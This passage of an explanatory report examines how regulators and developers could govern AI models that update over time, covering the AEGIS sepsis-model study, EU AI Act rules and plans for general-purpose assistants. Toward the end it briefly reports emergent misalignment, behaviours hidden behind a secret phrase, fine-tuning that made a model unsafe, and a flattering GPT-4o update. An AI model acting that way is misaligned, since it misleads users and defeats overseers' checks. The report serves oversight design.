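Afdideh and colleagues built software, AEGIS, that makes such decisions each time a model is ready for an update. It can approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians for review, or reject it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use. They tested AEGIS on a simple model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and scored every version on the same 4,067 patients.

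The original model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases. One later version detected 70.2%, which was above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original. This exceeded the 1.5-point tolerance, so AEGIS sent the version to clinicians. The previous version had detected 80.9%, although with more false alarms. A comparison with the original alone therefore did not show the 10.7-point drop from the previous version, which is a good reason for FDA to ask for both comparisons.

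In the last round, the researchers corrupted the new data. The retrained model detected only 42.8% of cases, and the version in use also failed on the corrupted batch. AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. An operator in that position has no safe version to use. The plan should specify what happens then, for instance that doctors work without the software.

The researchers designed these later rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the results are weak evidence of how well AEGIS would catch unexpected problems. In a more realistic test, AEGIS compared patients from two hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, it always detected the difference and raised no false alarms on patients from the same hospital. But it detects only changes in the patients' data, so it would miss a change in how those data relate to sepsis.

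Reports from hospitals may not fill that gap. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because one isn't a reportable event.

### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to many more products. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. For many uses outside regulated products, the provider can do the assessment itself, so no outsider necessarily approves the list of future changes.

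Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

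Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month on employers' decisions. Its documentation could specify the data, a minimum accuracy and the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. If the company began judging applicants' personalities from videos, which the documentation didn't mention, it would probably need a new assessment.

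Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later. If hiring software ranks people from one town too low, employers will interview fewer of them, and next month's data will make applicants from that town look even worse. The article also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

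Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. These logs would help investigators trace behaviour, but the article doesn't explicitly require providers to keep a copy of every version's weights, which investigators would need to rerun an old version. Providers must keep the logs in their control for at least six months, so if a fault takes a year to surface, the relevant logs may already have been deleted.

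*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a description of future changes must be. "Retrain monthly to improve accuracy" might be enough, or the provider might have to describe every test. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet sets up an equivalent of FDA's plans. Medical devices must also satisfy the EU's device regulation, which has no explicit provision for algorithms that keep learning. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that this gap may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

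Providers have time to wait for clearer guidance because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Updates to general-purpose models

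The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because customer support isn't on the Act's list. The model behind it may fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These require developers to keep their technical documentation up to date. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, such as help with building weapons.

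The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, is more specific about updates. A developer that signs it must revise its safety report on a model if something, such as further training or access to new tools, materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the updated model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

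The six-month rule matters because many updates may each be too small to trigger a review. A model updated weekly would go through about 26 versions between reports, and one updated at Composer's fastest pace about 875. Under the code, the developer judges which updates changed the model materially.

The rules also largely leave out businesses that adapt someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a business generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The shop's weekly adapter would use a tiny fraction of that. Yet Guo and colleagues made a model unsafe with only 100 harmless examples, so computing power is a poor guide to which updates need attention.

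### Writing a plan for a general-purpose assistant

Approving changes in advance suits the patient monitor because it has one narrow task and doctors can determine whether a patient became unstable. The same parts of a plan are much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant.

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | General-purpose assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Detecting instability in intensive care | Almost any task a user can describe |
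| Permitted change | Fewer false alarms | New facts, skills and habits from stated kinds of data |
| Correct answer | Whether the patient became unstable | Often disputed, as with whether a reply was too flattering |
| Protected behaviour | Sensitivity | Refusals, honesty, privacy and many others |

In the plan, the developer would have to specify which parts of the assistant may change (memory, adapters or all the weights) and which experience it may learn from. The developer would also need to set a limit on total change from a fixed reference version, a test and margin for each protected behaviour, and separate rules for automatic changes and for changes that affect only one user. The plan should also specify who can stop an update, when to roll back, and what to do if the older version is unsafe too.

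The FDA's requirement that a device stay within its intended use would add little protection for an AI assistant, because almost nothing is outside an assistant's intended use. Protection would have to come from the list of behaviours that updates must not damage, and nobody can make that list complete. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared on subjects that a developer working on coding skills would have had no particular reason to test. Other behaviours appear only after a secret phrase or in a long conversation that uses several tools.

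A longer list helps, but it makes good updates harder to approve. Suppose the plan protects 200 behaviours, and each test passes a harmless update 95% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that a harmless update passes all of them is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035,$$

or about 1 in 28,500. To approve 90% of harmless updates, each test would have to pass them 99.95% of the time. With the chance of accepting an unacceptable loss held at 5% per test, that takes a little over twice as many items for each of the 200 behaviours.

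The shop is in a better position to plan changes in advance than the developer of a general-purpose assistant, because it can limit its assistant to orders, returns and warranties, check most answers against a written policy, and enforce refund limits in ordinary code. Its plan could allow weekly updates on return periods and couriers while requiring a separate review before the assistant gives advice on recalled products.

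The shop and the developer could also follow FDA's approach to the monitor's unexpected ability and require a review of any notable change that the plan doesn't list, even if the update passed every test. This would apply only to changes that somebody noticed, but it would have covered the flattering GPT-4o update, because some expert testers had noticed a change in its tone.
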